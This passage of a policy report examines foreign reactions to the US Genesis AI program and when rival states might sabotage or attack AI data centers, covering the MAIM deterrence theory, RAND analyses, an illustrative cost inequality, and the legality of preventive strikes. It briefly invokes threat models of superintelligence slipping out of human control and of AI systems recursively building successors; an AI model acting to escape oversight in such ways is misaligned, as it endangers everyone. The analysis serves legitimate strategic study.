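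A month after the Genesis order, Putin discussed "additional measures" for AI in security and defense with the permanent members of his Security Council, and addressed the defense minister, Andrei Belousov. The war in Ukraine seems a likelier reason for the discussion than the American order, since Business Magazine's *Putin Discussed AI Development Measures with Security Council* (2025) also mentions an earlier meeting on how the war's lessons should affect arms programs.

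www1.ru's *The Kremlin Discusses a Complete Transition to Sovereign AI* (2026) describes a further meeting, in April, about linking AI to national defense. Putin wanted Russian developers to build and train their basic models without relying on foreign algorithm libraries. So Russia's president has personally asked for homegrown AI models and tied them to defense, which is closer to a militarized state program than anything at Portsmouth or Paducah. Nothing in these reports says that the goal is AGI, though.

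Russia would also find it awkward to complain about AI computing on nuclear land. Rosatom, the state company that runs Russia's nuclear power stations, also makes the country's warheads, and it already has a large data center beside the Kalinin power station northwest of Moscow. An energy agency with both warheads and data centers may look normal to Russian officials.

In *Russia Is Not Even a Contender in the Global AI Race*, the economist Aleksei Kiselev (2026) gives another reason for Moscow's emphasis on sovereignty: Russia is too far behind to compete. He was writing for the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank whose Moscow office the Russian government closed in 2022, so he does not speak for the Russian establishment. He argues that the war, sanctions and the departure of skilled workers have widened Russia's technological gap. Research spending has hardly changed as a share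 of the economy since 2010, and Russian AI systems such as GigaChat are niche products sold mainly to the state. The most successful Russian-founded technology firms now operate abroad, including Nebius, a Netherlands-based company with a multibillion-dollar contract to supply Microsoft with AI computing.

Kiselev says American companies lead the AI revolution, and he thinks innovation depends on secure property, independent courts and limits on the powerful. He does not discuss Genesis, but his explanation of America's lead is almost the opposite of the Manhattan Project reading. His remedy for Russia would therefore be to free its companies from the state, whereas Putin wants the state to direct more of the work.

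The searches found no study of Genesis by a Russian institute. Russian military planners may well have written about it for their superiors, and their views could be much darker than Alimov's.

### Japan buys in

Japan became the first foreign partner in Genesis on June 4, 2026. The Department of Energy's *United States and Japan Announce Historic $1 Billion Partnership* (2026) says each country plans to contribute $500 million over five years, subject to future budgets. Eleven joint teams will bring together twelve of the department's laboratories and twelve Japanese research institutions. FedScoop (2026) reported that the teams would work on some of the mission's challenges.

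The joint teams will have access to the Energy Department's supercomputers and to Fugaku, a Japanese machine that was once the world's fastest. They will work on quantum information science, fusion, biotechnology, advanced materials, particle physics and laboratories where robots run experiments. In some of the first planned projects, RIKEN (Japan's largest research institute), the University of Tokyo and a national materials institute would develop automated laboratories with American partners. Others would improve particle accelerators, on which the two countries have worked together for decades.

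Japan's science and industry ministries joined Genesis, but its defense ministry is not part of the announcement. Yasuyoshi Kakita, a vice-minister at the science ministry, said computing resources were essential to "research excellence and industrial competitiveness". Takehiko Matsuo, his counterpart at the industry ministry, promised that Japan would act as a "trusted partner" to Genesis in next-generation computing. Both statements appeared in an American press release, which was unlikely to include doubts. Japan is also promising money, which is better evidence of its support than the statements are.

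Japan is to put about 67 times as much money into gas plants at Portsmouth as into its share of the Genesis partnership. SoftBank, a Japanese group, also backs the company that will own the data center there. Such Japanese involvement would be very strange in a secret American weapons program.

### Would a secret weapons program take partners?

Having foreign partners does not rule out a weapons program, since the Manhattan Project had them. In August 1943, Roosevelt and Churchill signed the Quebec Agreement, which merged Britain's bomb project into the American one. British scientists worked at Los Alamos, and Canada supplied uranium and hosted a laboratory for reactor research. The two leaders also agreed that neither country would use the bomb against third parties without the other's consent.

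The Quebec Agreement, however, was secret until 1954, whereas the Energy Department announced the Japanese partnership at a press event and gave the amounts and research fields. The day before, the US government's contact point had added Genesis to the OECD's AI Policy Navigator, a public register of policies from more than 80 jurisdictions and organizations, and described it as a program to transform scientific research. That entry is weak evidence by itself, because the US government wrote it. The joint teams are better evidence, because scientists from twelve Japanese institutions would notice if the science were a cover for something else. Japan is also the only country to have suffered nuclear attack, and its public would be furious with the government if Japanese scientists turned out to be working on American warheads.

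The choice of partner also suggests that Genesis is not mainly a weapons program. If it were, Britain would have been the obvious country to bring in first, because it already works with the United States on nuclear weapons under a 1958 agreement that lets the two countries share warhead designs.

All this supports the view that the science in Genesis is real. It doesn't show that the whole program is harmless, because the United States can share fusion and biotechnology with Japan and keep the weapons challenges to itself. None of the fields in the Japanese announcement is explicitly about weapons. The department has 17 laboratories, so the twelve could exclude all three weapons laboratories. A suspicious reader could also point out that accelerators and fusion experiments have uses in weapons research.

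Joining Genesis also doesn't give Japan access to the companies that are trying to build AGI. Japanese scientists will be able to use the laboratories' supercomputers, but the partnership gives Tokyo no say in what OpenAI trains at Portsmouth. SoftBank's company will be the landlord there, but landlords don't normally get to inspect their tenants' models. If one of the American companies were close to AGI, Japan might not find out through Genesis.

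*A Costly Illusion of Control*, an American analyst's 2025 essay in the Egyptian journal The Cairo Review, made this complaint before Genesis existed. It argues that the US government and the leading AI companies are moving toward closed development, which will make it harder for other governments, including allies, to tell how close anyone is to AGI. It also comes nearer to the Manhattan Project reading than any foreign official does, saying that the Trump administration is working closely with the companies to make sure that "the government is able to take control" as AGI approaches. The essay gives no evidence of that intention, but the claim fairly describes what a rival might fear. It warns that uncertainty about progress toward AGI could lead either side to consider attacking data centers, and calls for an international safety framework that includes China.

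Even countries that will never be partners could use the open-weight models that the Department of Energy plans to release. Beyond that, Japan mainly gets time on the machines and a part in the experiments.

### Britain and South Korea

Britain's agreement is looser than Genesis and came two months earlier. The White House's *Memorandum of Understanding*, which the two governments signed at Chequers on September 18, 2025, covers AI, civil nuclear power, fusion and quantum technology. British and American researchers would get time on each other's national AI computing resources. The two countries' scientific institutions would jointly develop models and datasets for fusion, biotechnology and medicine, and an updated partnership between the Energy Department and Britain's science ministry would cover automated laboratories and computing. These plans are close to Genesis's aims.

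Some of the memorandum is about power as well as science. It calls the two countries each other's "most trusted security and defense partners", lists defense among the uses of quantum machines, and says they intend to beat "strategic competitors to market dominance" in nuclear energy. But it creates no legal obligations and commits no money. It takes effect only alongside progress on a wider trade deal, so Washington could hold it back in a trade dispute, as American officials reportedly did in December 2025. An ally that relies on American computing would probably worry more about that condition than about the comparison with the Manhattan Project.

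The British analyst Ipek Kara (2025) wrote *The Genesis Mission and the Future of AI-Enabled Research* for the Bloomsbury Intelligence and Security Institute two weeks after Genesis launched. Kara describes Genesis as an effort to speed up discovery, rebuild federal research, and reduce America's reliance on foreign suppliers and private monopolies. That last aim seems to conflict with the Chinese columnist Zhang Zhipeng's view that Genesis makes the government a tenant of the companies. Both could be right if the government is renting now because it hopes to own more later. Kara worries most about the vulnerability that comes with concentrated computing, which looks more serious since Iran's attacks on data centers.

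South Korea signed a similar memorandum in October 2025. In February 2026, its science minister, Bae Kyunghun, and Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratios, agreed to set up a working group to carry out the memorandum. Asia Business Daily's *Launch of Korea-U.S. Technology Prosperity MOU Implementation Working Group* (2026) lists the group's subjects as AI, research security, telecommunications, biotechnology, quantum technology, space and basic science. Bae spoke of "practical cooperation" and tangible results. The article does not mention Genesis.

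Korea's link to Genesis came through the national laboratories. In April, Julia Rock-Torcivia (2026), in *U.S. and Korea solidify AI-energy pact*, reported that the Korea Institute of Energy Research and several American national laboratories had agreed on a plan for using AI in the energy transition. She described the agreement as Genesis joining forces with a Korean program called K-Moonshot. One of the American partners is Lawrence Livermore, a weapons laboratory that also does civilian research, so its involvement is less alarming than it might sound. Readers can tell little from a laboratory's name about the work a foreign partner does there.

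Readers in Beijing may think all these agreements form a bloc. The Korean news site Digital Today wrote that through the Genesis partnership, Japan would formally join US efforts "to get ahead of China" in AI. Such a partnership can make Genesis look less like a secret weapons program, but China can still feel surrounded.

### India, the Gulf and the European Union

The only Indian evidence is a commentary in a minor outlet, Samvada World's *The Genesis Mission*, which is too little to show whether India's government sees Genesis as a model to copy. Its headline calls the program America's "Modern 'Manhattan Project for AI'". The text describes a national science program and a strategic reorganization of American research, with supercomputers, data and laboratories on one platform. The writer thinks the United States hopes to gain an advantage in fields of long-term strategic value. As in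 the Chinese articles that use the label, the Manhattan Project comparison refers to size and determination, not to a bomb.

The Gulf states have mainly sought American chips for data centers in their own countries, such as the 5-gigawatt campus that the United Arab Emirates and the United States announced for Abu Dhabi in May 2025. These data centers involve them in the American AI industry but not in the projects on US government land.

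The familiar complaint in Europe is dependence on American cloud companies, which Mario Draghi, the former Italian prime minister, warned about in a 2024 report for the European Commission. In November 2025, the Commission launched a pilot program, RAISE, to pool computing, data and researchers for AI in science. Both the report and the program came before Genesis, so they show existing European worries rather than reactions to Trump's order. The searches did not cover EU institutions or Gulf think tanks, some of which may well have written about Genesis since.

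### Rivals, allies and the Chinese readings

The table lists the readings that come with a clear response.

| Who | Date | View of the American effort | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alimov, Russian deputy foreign minister | Oct. 2026 | A race for victory that neglects human control | Sovereign equality; developers obey national laws |
| Putin | Nov. 2025 to April 2026 | Foreign AI is a source of dependence | Russian models, including for defense |
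| Kiselev, economist | July 2026 | Led by companies | Secure property and independent courts in Russia |
| Kakita and Matsuo, Japanese vice-ministers | June 2026 | A partner in science and computing | Join Genesis and pay half of the joint program |
| British government | Sept. 2025 | A partner in AI for science, before Genesis | Share computing and research |
| Bae, South Korean science minister | Feb. 2026 | A partner in strategic technology | Joint working group |
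| *The Cairo Review*'s American essayist | 2025 | Closed development, with the state ready to step in | A global safety framework that includes China |

US allies stress access to the American projects. Japan, Britain and South Korea talk about computing time, joint research and industry, and their official statements on these partnerships do not mention the warhead work in Genesis. They have an obvious reason to leave it out, since they want to join and have to justify the cost at home.

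China and Russia fit the pattern less well. None of the eleven Chinese items on Genesis is mainly about its weapons work, and Alimov didn't mention that work. In their criticism of American AI, China's Defense Ministry and Alimov have both warned about losing human control, and both governments appeal to sovereignty. These complaints are about how the United States uses or describes AI, and would still apply if every data center were on private land.

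Russia and China differ more in how they want to respond. Chinese analysts think their country can compete, so several study Genesis for ideas on running research. Putin wants independence from foreign systems, and Alimov wants rules that would restrain whoever is ahead, a natural request from a country that is behind. On this small body of evidence, how far behind a country is in AI explains its reading of the American projects at least as well as its relations with Washington do.

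## When would belief in a state AGI program give a rival reason to sabotage or attack it?

A government could believe that the United States is running a Manhattan Project for AGI and still not attack American data centers. To justify an attack, its leaders would also have to believe that AGI would give Washington an overwhelming advantage, that Washington would use it against them, and that an attack would delay AGI by enough to be worth the retaliation. Most published work on these beliefs comes from American and British researchers, who are guessing at how leaders in Beijing or Moscow would reason. CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a think tank report on how AGI could shape competition with China, suggests that interest is growing in Washington too.

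### Prevention and pre-emption

A state strikes pre-emptively when it believes an enemy is about to attack, and preventively when no attack is coming soon but it fears being weaker later. The usual example of pre-emption is Israel's destruction of most of Egypt's air force in June 1967, while Egyptian troops were massed near the border. Israel called the strike pre-emptive, though historians still argue about whether Egypt meant to attack. The usual example of prevention is Israel's 1981 bombing of Iraq's Osirak reactor, which could not have given Iraq a bomb for years.

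Portsmouth has no working computers yet, so anyone who attacked the site today to stop AGI would be acting preventively.

In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, Karl Mueller of RAND, an American policy research organization, deliberately defines a preventive attack loosely, as the use of armed force or related means, such as cyberattacks, to weaken an adversary before a possible conflict or to remove a threat. This covers sabotage and assassination as well as missile strikes, but not ordinary competition. "Preventive pressure" is a wider term that also includes diplomacy, export limits and espionage.

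### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) makes the best-known argument that states would attack one another's AI projects. Dan Hendrycks directs the research nonprofit Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang was then head of the data company Scale AI. They argue that a state with the only superintelligence could overwhelm its rivals as the conquistadors overwhelmed the Aztecs, and that if the state lost control of the system, everyone would be in danger. A rival has reason to fear both outcomes, so they argue that it would disable the project before either could happen.

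If every power expects its rivals to sabotage or attack a bid for dominance, none should dare to make one. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call this result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction (MAD). The resemblance is loose, because under MAIM a state threatens to strike before its rival has attacked anyone, whereas under MAD it threatens to retaliate after an attack.

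"Superintelligence Strategy" presents Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) both as a description of how states will behave anyway and as a policy that governments should make safer. Its escalation ladder starts with spying and covert sabotage, then moves through open cyberattacks to physical attacks on data centers and power supplies. The paper recommends that states discuss in advance which steps would follow which provocations, and that they build large data centers in remote places so that an attack would kill fewer people.

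An American Manhattan Project for AI, like the one the China commission proposed in 2024, is close to the worst case in this theory. Hendrycks and colleagues object that the plan relies on rivals accepting permanent inferiority, or the risk of everyone's destruction, without trying to prevent either. They expect it to provoke hostile countermeasures and make the United States less secure.

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) made a similar argument a few months earlier. A government races for superintelligence because it thinks the winner will gain a decisive military advantage and it puts its own survival first. If its rivals think the same way, they have a strong reason to stop it. Washington can't consistently believe both that superintelligence would let it dominate China and that China wouldn't try to stop it from building one.

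In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Oscar Delaney of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy estimates a chance of about 25% that MAIM would work as described, by multiplying three probabilities. He gives a 70% chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone built artificial superintelligence (ASI). If so, he gives a 60% chance that China would respond with sabotage or attacks severe enough to delay American AI by at least six months. If China did that, he gives a 60% chance that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war.

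The same figures give a 42% chance of serious Chinese attacks, and in about 17% of all cases China attacks and the United States does not back down. These are one researcher's judgments about a world in which the United States is heading for superintelligence alone. If they are right, MAIM would fail dangerously about two times for every three that it works.

### The RAND framework

In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, RAND researchers Burdette and Demelash (2025) consider what would push leaders toward war. They examine three scenarios and conclude that the probability of war is low in absolute terms. Delaney's estimates are not directly comparable because he counts cyberattacks as well as war.

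The newsletter Import AI quotes a revised version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, which lists four variables that affect the risk of such an attack: the nature of the expected shift in power, how well the various kinds of preventive action would work, what a state would lose by taking them, and whether leaders think conflict is inevitable anyway. Burdette and Demelash think preventive attack is most likely if leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect the change to be fast and the first mover's lead to last.

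Mueller lists four powers that enthusiasts expect from AGI: weapons and cyberattacks that nobody can resist, defenses that work even against a large nuclear strike, explosive economic growth, and propaganda that can remake another country's politics. The political scientist James Fearon, writing in the same volume, doubts the most frightening of these. To disarm a nuclear power, AGI would have to find and destroy practically all its weapons without a rehearsal. The target could protect its weapons with decoys, random movements, and computers cut off from any network, or find other ways to deliver a warhead. Fearon concludes that AGI would give its owner little power to coerce a nuclear-armed state.

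If Fearon is right, China and Russia have much less to fear than the MAIM argument implies. But Mueller points out that leaders' beliefs matter more than the truth. A leader who wrongly thought an American first strike would soon be possible would feel the same pressure as one who was right.

**Speed.** A slow shift gives a rival time to copy the technology, find allies or build more weapons. Delaney adds that a very fast one might be over before anyone noticed. He therefore thinks the dangerous pace is in between, where AI goes from automated research to superintelligence over months or years.

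A rival has little reason to start a war over a lead that would last only a year. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Peter Wildeford and Delaney doubt that either country could get far enough ahead, because American and Chinese AI were probably only months apart. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply that this could change quickly once AI systems do AI research without people, because the first country to reach that point could put an enormous number of artificial researchers to work and leave the others behind.

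Michael Mazarr of RAND doubts that an attack would work. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, he writes that neither the United States nor China could hit the hundreds of AI targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that frontier AI needs data centers too large and hot to hide underground easily, that most labs have poor security, and that the chip supply chain is fragile. Both points can be true, because it may be easy to ruin one training run but very hard to keep a rich country from starting another.

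A rival that sabotages or attacks the program risks retaliation, escalation to nuclear war, and lost trade. How much it risks depends a good deal on whether the victim can tell who did it. Unlike a missile strike, a fault in a cooling system might stay unexplained for months.

A leader who expects to fight the United States anyway may prefer to do so before the US has AGI. Delaney notes that attacks on American data centers would seem less outlandish if China and the United States were already fighting over Taiwan.

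Burdette and Demelash also find that a preventive attack is more likely to come from a state trying to keep a monopoly on AGI than from one trying to prevent a monopoly. If the United States got AGI first, Chinese data centers might be in more danger than those in Ohio, because the United States could see that the technology worked and might have new ways to attack with little effort or loss. A Chinese planner who understood this would have a further reason to act early.

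### A worked example

A simple inequality shows how these beliefs combine. An attack pays only if

p × L × s × d > C

where p is the chance that the American project brings a decisive advantage, L is the attacker's loss if it does, s is the chance that the attack succeeds, d is the share of the loss that the resulting delay averts, and C is the cost of attacking, including the risk of war. A large, fast and lasting shift in power makes L and d bigger.

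Suppose, with invented numbers, that L is 100, s is 0.5, d is 0.4 and C is 10. The value of C could stand for a one-in-ten chance of a war as bad as losing the AI race outright. For a rival that puts p at 0.05, the left side is 0.05 × 100 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 1, far below 10, so it does nothing. If the rival then accepts the Manhattan Project reading and raises p to 0.6, the left side rises to 12 and attacking becomes worthwhile. The two sides are equal at p = 0.5.

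| Invented case (L = 100 throughout) | p | s | d | C | Left side | Does it pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rival doubts that the project will matter | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 10 | 1 | No |
| Rival believes it is probably decisive | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 10 | 12 | Yes |
| Same belief, but most frontier compute is elsewhere | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 10 | 2.4 | No |
| Same belief, but the target is on military or nuclear land | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 15 | 12 | No |
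| Same belief, with quiet cyber sabotage instead | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1.2 | Yes |

The case where s is 0.1 probably best describes an attack on the federal sites today, since those sites hold only a small share of American AI computing. Destroying them all would barely slow the companies down.

The last row shows why sabotage is much more likely than bombing. The hypothetical cyberattack does little good, but its downside is so small that it becomes worthwhile once p passes 0.25. Mueller makes the same point about defense, that even a tiny chance of success can tempt someone if an attack has little downside.

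A rival also needs less reason to attack if it expects war anyway. If it thinks it has an even chance of fighting the United States whatever it does, an attack adds only half as much to the risk of war. C then falls from 10 to about 5, and the missile strike also becomes worthwhile once p passes 0.25.

An attack can satisfy the inequality and still be a worse choice than stealing the model or catching up. The inequality also treats L as fixed, though L depends on what coming second is worth. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, model a race between two countries in which the loser still gains something because it can adopt the winner's technology. In their model, each country can choose whether to speed up, but neither can attack the other. If leaders think second place is worth having, they have little reason to attack.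 Mueller suggests that China might be content to let the Americans reach AGI first, steal what it can and put the technology to better use. Beijing's published plans emphasize getting people to use AI, which fits that strategy fairly well.

The same reasoning makes Russia harder to predict. A country that cannot quickly follow the leaders in AI has more to lose. Hendrycks and Khoja think a state with weak AI might prefer outright war if it lost hope of disrupting or stealing the leaders' models. Delaney thinks Russia may have more reason than China to attack.

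### What federal land changes

If the Manhattan Project reading increases the danger, it probably does so mainly by raising p. A private company's AGI would not automatically give Washington a decisive advantage, because the company might refuse to cooperate or might sell the technology to everyone. Mueller thinks Chinese leaders might doubt that Washington could control and use AGI built by an American lab. A state program would remove that doubt, so a rival that mistook OpenAI's data center for one would overestimate p.

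Some foreign analysts, however, may never have had the doubt. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, cite research on how Chinese military researchers reacted to AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the best human Go players. The military researchers consistently treated the company's abilities as an extension of American state power. For analysts like these, moving a data center from private land to an Energy Department site would hardly change p.

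Federal land also raises C. An attack on a data center at Fort Bliss would be an attack on an Army post, whoever owned the computers. The Energy Department sites would be riskier to attack, because some are still contaminated and others still do weapons work. At Savannah River, for example, the government prepares the tritium for American warheads, and Washington might mistake sabotage there for the start of an attack on its nuclear arsenal.

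The two effects can cancel. Suppose moving a project onto federal land raises p from 0.4 to 0.6 and C from 10 to 15, with the other numbers unchanged. The rival compares 8 with 10 before the move and 12 with 15 after it, which is the same ratio.

But p and C do not apply to the same targets. Talk of a new Manhattan Project could make a rival more afraid of American AI as a whole, while the higher C protects only the data centers on federal land. The rival could leave Savannah River alone and attack a private campus in Texas, where C is still 10. The siting program could therefore put data centers outside the program at risk.

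The sites also only partly match the advice to build in remote places. They are far from big cities, as Hendrycks and colleagues advised, but Delaney also advised keeping data centers separate from critical military infrastructure. Portsmouth, a closed plant in a rural county, meets both conditions reasonably well, while Savannah River and the Army posts do not meet the second.

By 2030, size may matter more than any of this. OpenAI wants about 8 gigawatts at Portsmouth, roughly four times its total capacity in 2025. If so much of one company's computing ends up in one place, s will rise for anyone who wants to stop that company, and it would rise just as much on private land as on government land.

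### Can a rival tell what it is seeing?

The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold thinks the weakest part of MAIM is the assumption that states can watch each other's progress. Arnold gives four reasons in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025). Chips and data centers are poor measures of progress because a better algorithm can matter more. The Chinese company DeepSeek showed this in January 2025 with a strong model that needed much less computing. Progress may also come in bursts too quick for intelligence agencies to track, and the work is spread over many labs and sites. Finally, the spying needed to follow it can look like theft, or be theft, and worsen relations.

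A rival can then see an AGI program where there is none, or miss a real one. Arnold imagines American spies noticing that China is stockpiling advanced chips and concluding that it is racing ahead, when it is really preparing a national cloud computing service. In this scenario, Washington sabotages the project and China retaliates. In the opposite case, the spies miss a new model design and learn of a Chinese superintelligence only after it exists. A government that is afraid enough of missing a real program will accept a high risk of mistaking a harmless project for one.

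The federal sites can easily lead an analyst into the first kind of error, because they are visible from space and have nuclear histories, and because officials keep mentioning the Manhattan Project. None of this shows what a tenant is training. An analyst could learn more about that from a source inside the company.

Hendrycks and Khoja answered Arnold and other critics in September 2025. They agree that poor visibility could lead states to attack early or by mistake, but say that the race itself creates this danger, which would exist even if nobody had proposed MAIM. They propose improving visibility through inspections, chip location checks, and regular talks. They also expect the step from automated AI research to superintelligence to take months or years, which would leave time to respond.

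This is a fair defense of MAIM as a policy, since critics of a deterrence plan should compare it with the alternatives. But it does not reduce the present risk, because the inspections do not exist. A government that acted on the theory today would be relying on the kind of evidence that Arnold distrusts.

### Where is the line?

Mazarr, Mueller and a third RAND researcher, Iskander Rehman, object that there is no obvious threshold at which a state should attack. Each side would study the other's work with near paranoia, and the three researchers fear a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Delaney adds that a leader could exploit the lack of a threshold by adding computing gradually, so that no single step seemed worth a war.

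Hendrycks and Khoja draw the line at "intelligence recursion", their term for AI systems that develop the next generation of AI entirely by themselves. They also argue that deterrence can work without precise lines. American generals have said that a severe enough cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and no rival has tested how severe it would have to be, though nobody knows. Delaney similarly says that Russia is probably more careful because it does not know exactly which incursion would lead a NATO country to shoot down its aircraft.

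The comparison with the power grid seems to make MAIM look stronger than it is. An attacker knows whether it has blacked out a country, but a company that uses AI to help develop AI, as companies already do, may not know which month the work became fully autonomous, and a foreign government would know even less.

Hendrycks and Khoja also concede that a threat to sabotage a rival for reaching "AGI" would be too vague to deter anyone. The line they propose depends on what the machines are doing, not on who owns the land, so a private lab in San Francisco could cross it and an Energy Department laboratory using AI to study fusion would not. Even for supporters of MAIM, then, belief in a state AGI program would not justify sabotage without evidence of large-scale automated AI research.

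### Other ways to prevent an attack

Mueller groups the ways of preventing such attacks into protecting the target, threatening to retaliate, and reassuring the rival. In the inequality, protection lowers s and d, threats raise C, and reassurance lowers p or L.

Mazarr prefers a strategy of protection and reassurance, which he calls Resilient Equilibrium. The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects. The United States would also watch Chinese progress closely, invest enough to avoid falling far behind, and make its AI industry and society hard to cripple. It would hide, disperse, harden and duplicate parts of its AI infrastructure so that an attacker would gain little.

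Mazarr's recommendation depends heavily on his forecast that superintelligence will arrive unevenly, through many small steps, so that no one moment would offer total dominance. He published the forecast in early 2026, and AI has since advanced fast enough that a leader in Beijing might not want to rely on it. He acknowledges that leaders who expected a sudden change might act on that belief even if it was wrong.

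In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) put even more weight on enduring the transition to AGI. They want the United States to make its AI industry more resilient and prepare to counter any new military capabilities AI gives its adversaries. Their strategy aims to avoid a disaster during the transition, whoever reaches AGI first, rather than to win the race or slow it down.

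Portsmouth is hard to square with this advice. Ten gigawatts in one county is the opposite of dispersal, even if the government adds fences.

Supporters of MAIM and of resilience also disagree about whether to harden data centers. Hendrycks and Khoja warn that a rival could take heavy protection as proof of a bid for dominance. Mazarr thinks protection reduces tension because it makes attacks pointless. A rival will probably see guards as ordinary security if the data center's tenant and purpose are public, but as a sign of a secret weapons program like the Manhattan Project if nobody will discuss them.

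Reassurance is the easiest of the three approaches to try, but the hardest to make credible. Patell and Guest ask how the United States could persuade rivals that it would not use AI to destroy them, even if it became able to. Promises are weak evidence because an insincere state can make them too. Sacrifices are normally more convincing, because only a sincere state would make them. But a state that meant to dominate everyone would gain even more than a peaceful one from being left alone until its AI was ready, so it would be willing to make the same sacrifices to seem harmless.

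Patell and Guest describe two further problems. The United States could become so powerful that today's penalties would no longer deter it, because a state with a superintelligent workforce would hardly miss a few hundred billion dollars in forfeited assets. A future president might also have different aims from the current one. They suggest several partial measures, such as writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that define how American AI models should behave. A stronger guarantee, that no American AI could ever help to destroy another state, would require proof that the United States had no secret data centers or undisclosed models, which nobody can yet provide.

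Their conclusion is more hopeful than this suggests, because a rival does not need complete reassurance. It may doubt that AI can bring decisive advantage, that the United States is about to get it, or that the United States would abuse it. In the worked example, lowering p from 0.6 to 0.45 would be enough to prevent the missile strike. Small steps might do that, such as the Energy Department publishing its leases and explaining what it meant by saying that Portsmouth could have dedicated support for national security research.

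CSIS's *AI and Grand Strategy* argues for restraint, but the think tank also published the opposite advice in the essay by Kwon and Jensen, which called for a second Manhattan Project involving the Army.

Restraint addresses a rival's fear that Washington would misuse superintelligence, but not the fear that Washington would lose control of it. Supporters of restraint seldom mention this limit. Good American intentions would not reassure a rival worried about an accident, which would want evidence that the system was safe.

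### Tempting, lawful and justified

An attack that benefits the attacker on balance can still be illegal or wrong. The inequality includes only the attacker's gains and losses, not the harm to people killed at the site or to everyone who would have benefited from the medicines or clean energy that the machines helped to discover.

The UN Charter forbids states to use force against one another, except when the Security Council authorizes it or in self-defense "if an armed attack occurs". Many governments accept that a state may also defend itself against an imminent attack. They often cite a formula from an 1837 border incident between Britain and the United States, under which the need for self-defense must be "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means". Any defense must also be necessary and proportionate. Very few governments accept a right to strike a danger still years off. The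 Security Council condemned the Osirak raid in 1981, and the United States voted in favor.

Building AGI is not an armed attack, whether a company or a government does it. A state AGI program on a former nuclear weapons site would therefore give China no more legal right to strike than a private one in Texas. China could take its fears to the Security Council, but the United States has a veto there.

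Hendrycks and Khoja say that pursuing dominance through superintelligence "can be considered an act of war" and that sabotaging it can be self-defense. They also call a rival with sole control of superintelligence an imminent threat. In the legal sense, an imminent threat requires an imminent attack, but sole control would give the rival only the power to attack. Their claim is better understood as a proposal to change the rules, and they say they expect norms to adapt.

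The law is less clear about covert methods. Espionage is not a use of force, while a cyberattack that set fire to a power station probably would be. Lawyers disagree about whether a cyberattack that ruins a training run without causing physical damage counts as force, though many would say it violates the victim's sovereignty.

Even during a war, an attacker could lawfully target only military objectives, which are things that make an effective contribution to the enemy's military action. A commercial data center would not qualify merely because the Energy Department owned the land. An attacker could much more easily justify, legally, striking one that supplied computing to the Army, as the planned center at Fort Bliss is supposed to.

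Moral philosophers are sometimes more permissive than the law. Michael Walzer, in *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), would allow a state to strike before an attack was imminent if its enemy clearly intended to harm it, was actively preparing to do so, and would become much more dangerous if the state waited. A rival might be able to argue that waiting is dangerous, but it would struggle to show intent, since the evidence so far is mostly officials' speeches about winning a race and a lease signed by a commercial chatbot company.

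The risk of losing control of superintelligence gives a rival a better moral argument for sabotage, because the risk doesn't depend on anyone's intentions and threatens people everywhere, including Americans. But the argument applies to every country that builds such a system, so a government that sabotaged American AI for this reason would have to hold back its own. Delaney thinks a China frightened enough to attack would probably agree to do that in exchange for an American slowdown. If so, China would have good reason to propose a mutual slowdown before trying sabotage.

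## Has any government acted against US AI computing, and on what grounds?

*Superpowers and AGI*, a report published on August 27, 2026, started a public argument about bombing Chinese data centers to stop AGI. Its American author, Jacob Stokes, worked on national security in the Obama administration and is deputy director of the Indo-Pacific program at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. The report's reasoning could also apply to American data centers, and it led several Chinese commentators to discuss publicly what such attacks would mean.

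### What Stokes proposed

In the summary CNAS published with the report, Stokes makes nine recommendations, and airstrikes are not among them. One is to run a scenario exercise on under what conditions and how Washington would intervene to keep China from reaching AGI. Another is to prepare to reverse engineer or steal the technology if China gets it first. Most of the others are milder. Stokes wants Washington to track the inputs to AGI, keep American technology out of Chinese AI, open talks with Beijing that cover AGI, and cushion the effects on American society.

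Exercises of this kind are fairly routine. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes a series that RAND already runs, in which a mock national security adviser leads participants through an imagined crisis over AGI.

Stokes himself raised the idea of military strikes. *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes* (Wilkins, 2026) quotes him as writing that "data centers can be bombed with conventional munitions." He also discussed preventive strikes, before China had AGI. At an online event on September 3, he said the Pentagon, the National Security Agency and others should start working out what intelligence they would need to justify such measures. He acknowledged that strikes could lead to a general war.

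The idea became more definite with each retelling. In his summary, Stokes recommends an exercise. In Wilkins's headline, Stokes says it is time to consider strikes. The OECD's *US Think Tank Proposes Military Strikes on Chinese AI Data Centers*, an AI-written entry in a register of AI incidents, describes the strikes as a proposal. Anyone who learned of the report from that entry would probably think CNAS wanted strikes on China.

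Stokes's analysis gives little support for a military attack. He argues that AGI "would not automatically convert to geopolitical dominance", because a state would still have to turn it into wealth, weapons or influence, and sometimes could not do so at a reasonable cost. This is a reason to set p, the chance of a decisive advantage in the earlier inequality, fairly low. Stokes also warns that AGI's arrival may be gradual or hard to observe, which would make an attack difficult to time.

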